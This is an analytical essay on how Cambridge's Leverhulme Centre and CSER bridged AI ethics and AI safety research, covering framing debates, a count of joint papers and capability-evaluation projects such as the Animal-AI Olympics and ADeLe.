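Most people would call facial recognition a near-term issue because the systems already exist. That label suits a study of wrongful arrests, but it hides research into whether constant surveillance with the same technology could make a dictatorship impossible to remove, an extreme effect that might last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone fear that researchers have neglected the long-run effects of current systems for this reason. Both place most of their own research in or near that area.

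Disinformation is even harder to classify. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay on the same theme, considers what might happen if language models became a regular part of fake online personas. One group might study the effect on the next election, and another whether democracies will be able to agree on basic facts in 2050. Calling the subject near-term leaves out the second group, but calling it long-term suggests that nothing needs to be done before the election.

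Loss of control is at the far end for capabilities, certainty and extremity, so "long-term" seems to suit it better, except on timing. Häggström proposes dropping the term because forecasts have shortened. In 2020 a leading forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

This case also shows a weakness in the four dimensions. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that the old labels don't distinguish when an issue arises from how long its consequences last, but they then put both under "impacts". Loss of control could begin soon and be permanent. A single position on the impacts scale cannot record both facts, but adding a fifth dimension would make that possible.

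Still, the old labels have lasted because there are two clusters of research. As Prunkl and Whittlestone accept, the four dimensions tend to be correlated. A study of wrongful arrests is at the near end of all four, and a study of loss of control is at the far end of at least three. The labels do the most harm to research that falls between the two clusters.

In their essay, the Cambridge researchers recommend more of this in-between work, on what AI might do over the next five to fifteen years. They argue that near-term research tends to react to scandals, such as the discovery of racial bias in the scores that courts and parole boards used, and that research on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions now. They see this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects become clear only after it has become hard to change. Effects five to fifteen years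 away might be close enough to predict and still leave time to act. But if the shorter forecasts are right, human-level AI might arrive within that period. "Mid-term" would then cover everything from fake personas to human extinction, and could become as confusing as the two labels it was meant to supplement.

### What clearer categories leave unsettled

Better categories can clear up misunderstandings. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who argued against the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for the threat did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

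Differences in values would also remain. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone who prioritizes the worst off will probably study social justice, whatever they think about certainty and extremity. Two researchers who filled in the table above identically might even argue more, once they could no longer attribute their differences to vocabulary.

Even on a single problem, the two sides may want different things. Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety frames alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics frames it as a problem of justice. Suppose engineers made police facial recognition accurate for everyone and made it do exactly what its operators intended. Someone concerned only with control might be satisfied, but someone concerned with justice might be more worried than before, because the police could now follow a minority community without making mistakes. These two people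 would agree about the system, its effects and how certain those effects are, but disagree about whether the police should have it.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) hope that ordinary risk management can make such disagreements more productive. They plot risks by likelihood and impact, and tentatively rate runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but lower in overall impact. Using two dimensions is simpler than using four, and the chart lets people see where they differ. But Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics regard the choice of which risks to measure as political and would not accept the chart as neutral.

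### Stix and Maas on agreeing without the same reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) based their proposal on the idea that people who cannot agree on why AI is dangerous may still agree on a law. Charlotte Stix was a doctoral researcher in Eindhoven who had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas was a researcher at CSER. They worried that if experts quarrelled, policymakers would treat them as rival interest groups and discount them all. They also thought time was short, because early framings of a new policy field tend to last.

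Stix and Maas borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people settle on a rule or decision and leave aside their disagreement about the reasons for it, so nobody has to give up a belief. Stix and Maas say that agreements of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They think the method suits cases where a shared practical problem is urgent and the disagreement looks intractable, at least in the time available.

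They suggest using it for norms about publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI and policies against disinformation. Their fourth example is AI that covertly steers what people see and do. A bill might, for instance, forbid governments to secretly use AI to shape citizens' opinions, and let inspectors check. An ethicist might support the bill to protect privacy and to stop officials from gaining unaccountable power. A long-termist might support it because a government with such tools could make its own values permanent, a danger known as value lock-in. The bill need not mention either reason, so both can support it. It also doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, so it may stay useful for longer.

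Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can fail if circumstances change and expose a disagreement that the parties never discussed. Suppose the long-termist and the ethicist backed the bill without comparing their reasons, so neither knew where their agreement ended. Years after the bill passes, a government wants to use AI to watch for people building dangerous systems, and says the monitoring must be secret to work. The long-termist might accept an exemption to prevent a catastrophe, while the ethicist sees the surveillance that the bill was supposed to stop.

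Agreeing early can also cut short an argument that might have led both sides to prefer a different policy. Stix and Maas therefore regard the method as a stopgap, and admit that it assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people would deny. The two sides might also agree on something too vague to matter, such as a statement that developers should be responsible, which almost anyone could sign. A certification scheme with named safety tests would commit them to something specific. If they settle for the vague statement, they get no policy and have also stopped discussing their differences.

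A further obstacle, according to Sætra and Danaher, is that some critics object to associating with the other side as well as to its reasons. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. Other critics think that talk of extinction helps AI companies avoid regulation. For these critics, a joint campaign has a drawback even if they fully support the bill, because it lends credibility to people whose influence they want to reduce. Sætra and Danaher see a possibility, "perhaps slim", of a limited truce on matters such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

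Some people who work on present harms are less wary. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, although its own work is on the present and near future. It objects to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence getting outsized attention while existing models urgently need governing. An organisation with that view could support a specific rule alongside safety researchers, provided the campaign for it didn't focus entirely on superintelligence.

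The historical cases in Stix and Maas support the claim that experts have more influence when they are united, but they are weaker evidence that experts can be united without sharing reasons. Stix and Maas argue that a bitter public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left nanotechnology with a caricatured image and deprived its researchers of a chance to promote responsible development. By contrast, they credit biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 with setting shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, and a group of technical and social scientists with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. The scientists who opposed missile defences spread a common understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, so they seem to have agreed on much of the theory too. The Universal Declaration is a better precedent for unity without shared reasons,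 but its negotiators were not rival groups of researchers competing for grants.

### What CFI's record can test

CFI was a good place to try out these ideas because it had ten years of core funding, staff on both sides and an executive director who had argued in print for bridging the divide. If researchers on each side have good reasons to take the other's work seriously, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh claimed, some of them should have written papers together, or at least used each other's results. A shortage of such papers would suggest that the connections are too weak to overcome differences of discipline, career and values, though it would not prove that the problems are unrelated.

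On a chart of capabilities against impacts, Prunkl and Whittlestone placed the AI Now Institute in the corner for immediate effects of current systems, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI mostly among long-run effects. They wrote that CFI covered a much wider range, and its list of programmes supports this. But a wide range doesn't show that a centre's researchers collaborate, since two people working at opposite corners of the chart could produce it without ever speaking. Papers on the lasting effects of current systems would be better evidence, especially if people who study justice and people who study catastrophic risk had written them together.

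The proposal by Stix and Maas is the easiest to check, because policy agreements usually leave documents. Good evidence would be a submission asking a government for a specific rule, signed by both CFI's justice researchers and CSER's risk researchers. The evidence would be stronger if both groups kept supporting the rule after the technology changed. A joint statement in favour of responsible AI would be very weak evidence.

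Cooperation among researchers at Cambridge could not establish that today's regulations will shape advanced AI or that loss of control is likely. It also could not settle whether people alive now should come before future generations.

The papers are only modest evidence that the two communities agreed. Cave has since led a large project on justice and AI, so his article with Ó hÉigeartaigh arguably represents both sides. The later papers lean towards the long-term side. Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Whittlestone had funding from the Long-Term Future Fund and Maas was at CSER. Stix and Maas also thank Baum, Prunkl and Whittlestone for comments, so several of the people calling for a bridge already knew and read one another. Researchers who joined a mixed centre were probably more willing than most to work across the divide. Others might still refuse even if these researchers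 managed it, but there would be less reason to expect it elsewhere if even they seldom did.

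## Did researchers from the two sides do joint work?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh followed their own advice and wrote several papers together. A few larger projects also brought ethics and safety researchers at Cambridge into contact. But some work on both concerns came from one person interested in both, or from safety researchers writing about ethics among themselves. Such work suggests that the subjects are compatible, but it is little evidence that the two groups worked together.

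### The directors' paper on an AI race

The first of the directors' papers came out a year before their article on bridging the divide. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the growing habit of describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage. They presented the five-page paper at the first AIES conference, where it shared the prize for best paper. In *Best Paper Award* (2018), CSER describes it as a joint paper by the executive directors of the two centres.

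Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real events. Companies were competing for a limited number of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. The paper considers the dangers of both an actual race and talk of one. In a race, a developer who stops to test a system may lose to one who doesn't, so everyone has a reason to cut corners on safety and governance. A race could also make conflict more likely. Talk of a race can help start one, because a government that believes a rival is speeding up may speed up too, which gives the rival a real reason for alarm. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked what AI researchers could do about this, and briefly explored ways of describing the technology that might encourage cooperation.

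The subject suited both centres, since the paper is about a story that could make a catastrophe more likely. But safety researchers were already worried about careless development and war, and the abstract doesn't mention unfair treatment of any particular group, which many ethicists would have looked for first. The authors ran the two centres, so their cooperation is weak evidence that their researchers worked together.

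### The Global Politics of AI project

Kerry McInerney and Haydn Belfield are a better test, because their fields are further apart and neither was running a centre. According to her Leverhulme Centre profile, *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)*, she studies race, gender, political violence and AI, has co-edited a book on feminist AI, and is also a fellow of the AI Now Institute in New York. According to CSER's page *Haydn Belfield*, he was previously a researcher for a Labour MP and the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. At CSER he worked mostly on AI's implications for security.

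McInerney and Belfield co-chair CFI's Global Politics of AI project, which belongs to both AI:FAR and Narratives and Justice. According to CFI, the project brings together scholars from CFI and CSER and has three lines of research. The first covers international cooperation, including the effects of arms-race rhetoric and the agreements that countries may need if AI becomes transformative. The second examines how colonial history affects AI today, for example through labour, mining and language. The third follows surveillance and border-control technology as it moves between countries. Belfield's earlier work fits the first line best, and McInerney's fits the other two, so they could have divided the project between them. But both were interested in the arms race.

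LCFI's description of the project lists no publications, and McInerney and Belfield appear not to have written a paper together. Each has written about the arms race separately.

Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, warned that exaggerated fears of a rival's progress can lead to costly and dangerous escalation. Their evidence came from the history of nuclear weapons. The United States built up its arsenal largely because it wrongly believed that first the Nazis and then the Soviets were ahead.

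In her article *Yellow Techno-Peril*, published in *Big Data & Society*, McInerney agreed that arms-race rhetoric could undermine safe and ethical AI, but thought that its critics had paid too little attention to racism. In 2022 and 2023 she followed the subject through daily news alerts, concentrating on American coverage. She found that commentators often described competition between the United States and China as a clash of civilisations, one Judeo-Christian and the other Confucian, which made compromise seem almost impossible. They also revived older fears of Asian domination, including the American panic about Japanese industry in the 1980s.

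McInerney's most concrete concern was that this rhetoric treats Chinese people as extensions of the Chinese state. She discussed the China Initiative, which the US government began in 2018 to counter economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage. McInerney advised journalists and policymakers to ask whether "arms race" was an appropriate term and to avoid confusing Chinese people with their government.

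The two arguments support similar advice for different reasons. If China were ahead in AI, Belfield's warning about exaggerated fears would be much weaker, but McInerney would still object to suspecting scientists because of their ancestry. Their overlap in advice is close to the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, although nobody seems to have negotiated it.

McInerney also used work from the safety side. She cited Belfield's article with Ruhl and the 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and identified a harm that both had mostly left out. She thanked Cave for his feedback. Her use of these papers is better evidence of an exchange of ideas than the project's place in two programmes, because she took up an argument from the safety side and changed it. Influence in the other direction is harder to find.

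Even so, the project may have been more McInerney's than the title of co-chair implies. It is part of the research on justice and sustainability that Stiftung Mercator funds, and Desirable Digitalisation names only her as its leader. That could just reflect whom the foundation was paying. Either way, at least one Mercator-funded project was open to scholars from CSER.

The co-chairs have also appeared in public together. CSER's *Technomoral Conversations* advertised a panel of six experts, including McInerney and Belfield, on the geopolitics of AI at the Edinburgh Futures Institute. I-X's *Global Politics of AI* describes a workshop at Imperial College London in which McInerney asked participants to imagine how AI might have shaped international politics in different futures. Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, had run more than thirty such exercises by autumn 2019. McInerney may have learned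 the method from colleagues on the safety side, though many people who study the future use similar methods.

Opposition to arms-race rhetoric at Cambridge also did not depend on CFI's mix of researchers. In June 2026, a different group at the university published an anthology against such rhetoric, which the Bennett School of Public Policy announced in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026).

### The report on trustworthy AI

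The largest collaboration was *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report published in April 2020. CSER lists 59 authors, starting with Miles Brundage of OpenAI. They include Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, and Adrian Weller, who leads CFI's Trust and Society programme. Prunkl and Stix, who had both written about the divide, were also authors.

CSER was already working on the subject a year earlier. In April 2019 Avin helped lead a two-day workshop on tools for building trust in AI development, with experts in AI, security and policy. CSER told its supporters that Belfield spent a month that summer at a leading AI company in San Francisco, where he worked with several kinds of organisation on a report, probably this one.

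The report is about "verifiable claims", meaning claims that outsiders can check. If an AI company says that its hiring system treats men and women equally, or that its chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon, a regulator needs a way to check this without relying on the company's word. The first claim would interest an ethicist and the second a safety researcher, but checking either one requires the company to accept outside scrutiny. Avin, Belfield and Weller returned to the subject in 2021 with *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, an article in *Science* with twelve authors.

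These publications are real joint work, but a list of 59 names is weak evidence that any two of those people worked closely together. Weller is also an imperfect representative of the ethics side, because his research already covered both safety and ethics before he joined a project on trustworthy AI. The more unusual partnership was between academics and employees of AI companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later came to doubt that partnership. Posting on the effective altruism forum as Sean_o_h, he explained that he had come to trust OpenAI more after working with its researchers on the report. Those researchers had endorsed ideas such as whistleblower protection and independent oversight, and had proposed some of them. Meanwhile, without their knowledge, OpenAI's leaders were putting clauses into contracts that would take away departing employees' equity if they criticised the company. He said that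 everyone at OpenAI who had worked on the report had since left, and he had the impression that some of them felt the company had used them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading safety researcher, thought he had probably contributed to the problem. When academics known for their concern about safety put their names beside those of OpenAI's policy staff, readers were likely to trust the company more. He had no complaint about working with ethicists, but his regret resembles a common accusation from the ethics side, that people worried about catastrophe make AI companies look more responsible than they are.

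### Jess Whittlestone's two subjects

Jess Whittlestone wrote with more people on both sides than almost anyone else at Cambridge. In its report for early 2019, CSER welcomed her to a project it shared with CFI, where she already worked.

CSER also mentioned that she was the lead author of a new report, *Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data, and Artificial Intelligence*. Her four co-authors were Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Cave and Kanta Dihal, who led CFI's research on stories about AI. They surveyed about a dozen sets of AI principles that organisations had proposed in the previous two years. They mainly suggested that AI ethics should now look at what happens when good principles conflict. For instance, a hospital might diagnose illness more accurately if it collected more data about its patients, but the patients would lose some privacy. The hospital couldn't resolve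 that conflict using a list that recommends both benefit and privacy.

This was AI ethics by almost any definition. Three years later, Whittlestone and Sam Clarke published a survey of AI's potential long-term impacts. After leaving CFI, Whittlestone contributed to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper on testing AI for severe dangers. AI:FAR's publication list, *Academic papers*, includes all of these.

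Whittlestone's work shows that a good researcher could contribute to both fields within a few years, but not that the fields collaborated. No other CSER researcher co-wrote the report on principles, and none of the ethicists who wrote it helped with the survey of long-term impacts. She could carry ideas between the groups, but an arrangement that relied on her would be vulnerable to her departure, and she left in 2021.

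### Advice to government

In 2019 people from both centres also advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the UK's national advisory body on AI, at a one-day workshop. They discussed how to foresee problems, how companies target people online, and misinformation. CSER names four participants: Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Belfield. All four had posts at CSER, and only Whittlestone had also published much on AI ethics. Online targeting and misinformation concern people on both sides, but the workshop is mainly evidence that the two centres cooperated.

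Written advice also tended to come from one side at a time. In 2019, Whittlestone, Alexandrova and Karina Vold sent the same advisory body evidence on the harms of online targeting. That year, Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave argued to the Committee on Standards in Public Life that governments should not automate value judgements. Belfield, Avin and Amritha Jayanti wrote to Parliament's Defence Committee about security in 2020. Avin, Whittlestone and three others wrote to a House of Lords committee on planning for risks in 2021.

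The philosophers mostly advised on ethics and the CSER researchers on security and extreme risks, though Whittlestone signed both kinds of submission. This division makes sense, since a committee on defence procurement has little reason to consult a scholar of algorithmic fairness. But it means that none of the submissions on AI:FAR's list clearly shows justice researchers and risk researchers agreeing on policy.

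The closest example of joint work is a 2020 response to the European Commission's white paper on AI. AI:FAR lists its six authors as Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Maas, Whittlestone, José Hernández-Orallo and Alexa Hagerty, who had co-written a review of the social and ethical effects of AI around the world. But CSER lists what appears to be the same response without Hagerty. Even if she did contribute, it would be a modest example, with one ethicist working alongside five people from the joint programme.

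### When safety researchers write about ethics

One of AI:FAR's research themes, *Governance, ethics and responsible innovation*, covers ethical principles, cooperation between cultures, international law and ways to involve the communities that AI affects. The papers it lists include studies of misinformation on Reddit and Twitter, a paper on AI in agriculture and a long report on governing the computing power behind advanced AI. Many would interest an ethicist, but their authors often came from CSER or other organisations that study AI governance.

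An article's title is a poor guide to who worked together. Two articles discussed AI ethics in the covid-19 pandemic, but only the later one clearly had authors from both sides. In 2020 Asaf Tzachor, Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh published *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*. Tzachor, Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh belonged to CSER, and Whittlestone had a post there. In 2021 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone wrote *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* for the *BMJ* with Cave, Nyrup and Rafael Calvo.

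Some safety researchers took part in the ethics field's own conferences, so it would be unfair to conclude that the safety side used ethics as a label to seem respectable. Belfield spoke at AIES in 2020 about activism by people who work in AI, and John Burden of AI:FAR co-wrote a 2023 FAccT paper on harms from increasingly independent systems.

Some of this work was also useful to ethicists. In July 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huw Price and the philosopher Yang Liu held a workshop where Chinese and Western researchers discussed obstacles to cooperation on AI. The following year Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone, Yang Liu and two researchers based in China, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, published a paper on the same subject. They argued that claims about differences in values between cultures often rest on untested assumptions. The researchers from the safety side had written about ethics without a specialist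 in race, but McInerney, who is one, later cited this argument in her criticism of the "clash of civilisations".

### Teaching

Students might learn about both AI ethics and long-term risk even if their teachers seldom wrote together. CFI's staff teach a Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society, whose title suggests that ethics comes first. Jonnie Penn has a teaching post on the course. Henry Shevlin was CFI's associate director for education before Google DeepMind hired him as a philosopher, as NDTV reported in *Google DeepMind Just Hired An Actual Philosopher*. CFI lists both Penn and Shevlin under AI:FAR.

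Students on an ethics course therefore had access to teachers with links to research on long-term risk. This doesn't show how much time the students spent on loss of control, because a lecturer who belongs to AI:FAR may teach only the history of computing or the philosophy of mind. Reading lists and dissertation topics would be much better evidence than job titles.

Engineering Safe AI, a student-run reading group, introduced master's and doctoral students to safety research so that they might consider careers in it. CSER said in its report for early 2019 that it was supporting the group.

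### Counting joint papers

Co-authorship gives a rough measure of how often the two sides worked together. Without duplicates, AI:FAR's list contains a little over a hundred papers and reports, the latest from late 2025. The list doesn't give authors' affiliations and shortens many of the longer author lists, so not every author can be assigned to a side. But the roles of some Cambridge researchers are clear enough to establish a minimum number of joint publications.

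At least six papers and reports have at least one author from each side. Anyone who has researched AI at CSER counts as being on the safety side. Other authors count as being on the ethics side if they have led or worked on Trust and Society, Narratives and Justice or the Mercator project. People whose position is unclear count for neither side. Whittlestone also counts for neither, because her job combined the two concerns.

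| Paper or report | Year | Ethics side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* | 2019 | Cave | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| *AI reflections in 2019* | 2020 | Cave, Dihal | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | 2020 | Weller | Avin, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* | 2021 | Cave | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* | 2021 | Weller | Avin, Belfield |
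| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | 2024 | Weller | Avin, Belfield |

Other reasonable rules would give a different number. AI:FAR leaves out the 2018 paper on the AI race, which would make the total seven. Treating Whittlestone as a safety researcher would add two publications on AI principles that she wrote with Cave. Raphael Hernandes, who worked on the Mercator project for journalists, wrote three papers with Giulio Corsi on AI, search engines and news. These would also count if Corsi belonged to the safety side, but most of his papers on the list are about misinformation and political bias, which are as much ethics subjects as safety ones.

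Dividing six by the total would not give a rate of collaboration, because the other papers may include ethicists whose affiliations are unclear. The six papers also vary in how much cooperation they needed. *AI reflections in 2019* appears to be an end-of-year round-up, which may have required very little joint writing.

Still, each of the six has Cave or Weller as an author. Cave ran CFI, and Weller already worked on both safety and fairness. Five of the six date from 2019 to 2021, and none of Cave's appeared after the year Whittlestone left. Her departure may have removed a useful link between the groups, though the directors could also have moved on to other subjects for unrelated reasons.

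Counting co-authored work probably understates the contact between the groups, because scholars in the humanities often write alone. McInerney's article drew on three publications by safety researchers and on comments from Cave, but it has only one author, so it does not appear in the count. Contact is much easier to detect when a safety researcher contributes a few paragraphs to a report with dozens of authors.

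That difference in habits cannot explain everything, because McInerney and Eleanor Drage have edited books together. But apart from Cave, no Narratives and Justice researcher on AI:FAR's staff list appears on its publications list.

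## Where does research on measuring intelligence and on digital minds belong?

Some people at CFI are neither ethicists nor safety researchers, so a count of joint papers by those two groups leaves them out. Many of them belong to the Kinds of Intelligence programme, where psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists compare the abilities of animals, people and machines. Others study whether an AI system could have a mind, and whether people would then owe it anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh counted much of Kinds of Intelligence as relevant to advanced AI, but the programme took its methods from animal experiments and from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits.

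### The Animal-AI Olympics

By 2019 AI programs had beaten the best human players of chess and Go. Developers usually tested such programs on tasks very similar to those they had trained on, so a high score didn't show that a program had learned anything it could use elsewhere. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) proposed testing AI the way comparative psychologists test animals.

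To test whether rats remember places, a psychologist might put food in each arm of an eight-armed maze. A rat that keeps returning to arms it has already emptied probably doesn't remember where it has been. Before concluding this, the psychologist has to know that the rat can walk, can see and wants food, and has to remove any smells that could guide a rat with no memory. With those precautions, the rat's success or failure is evidence about its spatial memory in particular.

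The team, whose members all had posts or affiliations at CFI, built a virtual arena for similar experiments. The AI controls a ball that has a single camera and can turn and move forwards and backwards. Green and gold spheres represent food, and red ones represent things to avoid. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, transparent tubes and boxes for the AI to push, and can switch off the lights to test whether it remembers the layout.

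The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition using this arena, ran in the second half of 2019. In their announcement, Crosby and Beyret wrote that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and "it is now time to tackle the easy ones". Entrants could train their agents however they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret.

The agents often failed the easy problems. The competition drew more than 60 entries, according to GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020). Its 300 tests fell into ten categories, such as finding a way round obstacles, telling larger amounts from smaller ones and understanding that hidden food still exists. In one group of 30 tests, an agent had to pass up a small reward for a larger one later, as chimpanzees and an orangutan had done in an earlier experiment. The best entrant passed 16 of these, and the ten best teams averaged 34%, according to the competition's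 website, *Animal-AI Olympics*.

Fifty-nine children aged six to ten also tried 40 of the tasks. A later paper, also titled *The Animal-AI Environment*, reports that they did significantly better than the best agents. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), the best agents kept up with children in only three categories: retrieving food, judging quantities and coping with the lights off. These results are for AI from 2019, but researchers still use the tests. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) compares language models with the children and the original entrants on the same 40 tasks.

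A list of scores doesn't explain why an agent fails a task. Suppose an agent sees food roll behind one of three walls and never finds it. It may not understand that hidden food still exists, forget which wall to look behind, or be unable to steer round the wall. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and steering, it probably doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), Burden, Voudouris and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a statistical model. They used the results of 68 entrants on 69 of the simpler tests to estimate how well each agent could see and navigate, and whether it favoured left or right. The model multiplies an agent's chance of seeing the food by its chance of reaching it, because steering well doesn't help an agent that can't see. Agents with similar total scores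 sometimes had quite different strengths.

### From explaining failures to predicting them

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) moved from explaining failures to anticipating them. Its contributors included researchers at CFI, CSER and the AI safety organisation FAR.ai. They argued that developers should prioritise predictability over performance.

Their main illustration is six self-driving cars. Each succeeds 62.5% of the time, averaged over all conditions, so a conventional test would rank them equally. But car A does badly only on winding roads and car B only in fog. The performance of cars C and D depends on both conditions together, while E and F fail in no obvious pattern. An owner who knows this about car A can travel safely by keeping it on straight roads, but the owner of car E can't do anything similar.

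The paper calls the conditions in which people can expect a system to work its "validity envelope". It defines unpredictability as the smallest average error any predictor could achieve within limits on its type and on resources such as data and computing power. Some error may remain however good the predictor is. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, the best forecast is a 70% chance of success every time. Under a common scoring rule, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the average error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21.

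Predictability can't be the only aim, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The researchers therefore look for a balance between good results and predictable ones. A "good result" might mean a correct, safe or fair answer, so the framework doesn't favour either ethics or safety.

### A worked example

The group's main method for making such predictions is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent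 person to answer.

Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four scales, which they leave unnamed. The numbers would suit one of the logic puzzles in the paper. Every A is a B, and some Bs are Cs. Nothing that is a C is also a D, but every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing does.)

| Scale | System's ability | Puzzle's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 |
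| Verbal comprehension | 4 | 1 |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 0 |

ADeLe predicts that the system will fail the puzzle, because the puzzle requires more logical ability than the system has. A single overall score would suggest that the system would succeed, because its average ability (2.25) is well above the puzzle's average demand (1.25).

The size of the gap matters too. An ability of 2 means that the system solves half of the problems at level 2, provided their other demands are lower. The chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as problems get harder:

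P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − demand)))

The number *a* sets how steep the curve is. If *a* is 1, the system has about a 12% chance of solving the puzzle by reasoning. Raising its logical ability from 2 to 5 would increase this to about 73%, while better verbal comprehension would make little difference.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and tested 15 language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the questions using written descriptions and examples of each level, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the researchers had added many more copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the model's ability would still have been 4.3.

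To predict success, the team trains a separate program for each model on the demands of past questions and whether the model answered them correctly, rather than comparing one pair of numbers. The programs were tested on how often they gave a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. They averaged 84% on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks, where guessing would achieve 50%. On familiar tasks, a language model trained to make the same predictions did just as well on this measure, but its stated probabilities were less accurate.

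Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the partners, reports about 88% accuracy in predictions for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks. This probably overstates the result. In the preprint, 88% is GPT-4o's figure on familiar tasks, and its figure on new tasks is 85%. Both figures come from a ranking measure, which isn't the percentage of correct predictions.

ADeLe also revealed faults in the benchmarks. A civil service exam that its designers offered as a test of logic also required a lot of knowledge and other skills. The ADeLe Team later checked how well 14 benchmarks matched their designers' claims about what they measured. Nine scored zero for agreement, and the best scored 40%. The team accepts that its first version has limitations and that AI has improved quickly since March 2025. The best of the original 15 models already succeeded often at the top level, so the scales need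 harder questions to measure current systems well.

### What a system tends to do

A system's abilities don't show how it will use them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to "propensities", or tendencies. Its examples include a system that can assign staff efficiently but favours one gender or age group, and a skilled communicator with little tendency to manipulate people.

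More ability generally helps, but a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very cautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a range of suitable tendencies instead of a single level of difficulty. For this question, the range runs from −3 to 1, on a scale where negative numbers mean seeking risk. The chance of success is close to 50% at either end and highest in the middle. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 without any instruction to take risks, so it would be only somewhat more likely than not to choose correctly.

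The researchers tested twelve models on four tendencies: risk-taking, introversion, answering questions without knowing the answer, and preferring red to blue. Considering tendencies as well as abilities improved predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks, but only by about two percentage points on the ranking measure. It made no clear difference on familiar benchmarks.

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026), Romero, Li and colleagues released material for measuring 28 tendencies, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism. They cited the EU's code of practice for AI as one reason to study tendencies. One language model wrote the questions and another judged which levels of a tendency each question suited. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of the questions and to within one level on 83.2%. This comparison checks whether the questions are consistent, but the researchers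 didn't use them to measure any AI system.

### Who uses the results

Two regulators might examine the same chatbot for different reasons. One has to decide whether hospitals may use it to answer patients' questions, and compares the demands of those questions with the chatbot's medical knowledge and its ability to recognise what it doesn't know. The other worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon, and compares its abilities with the demands of each step. Both could use the same measurements, although high scores in biology would reassure the first regulator and alarm the second.

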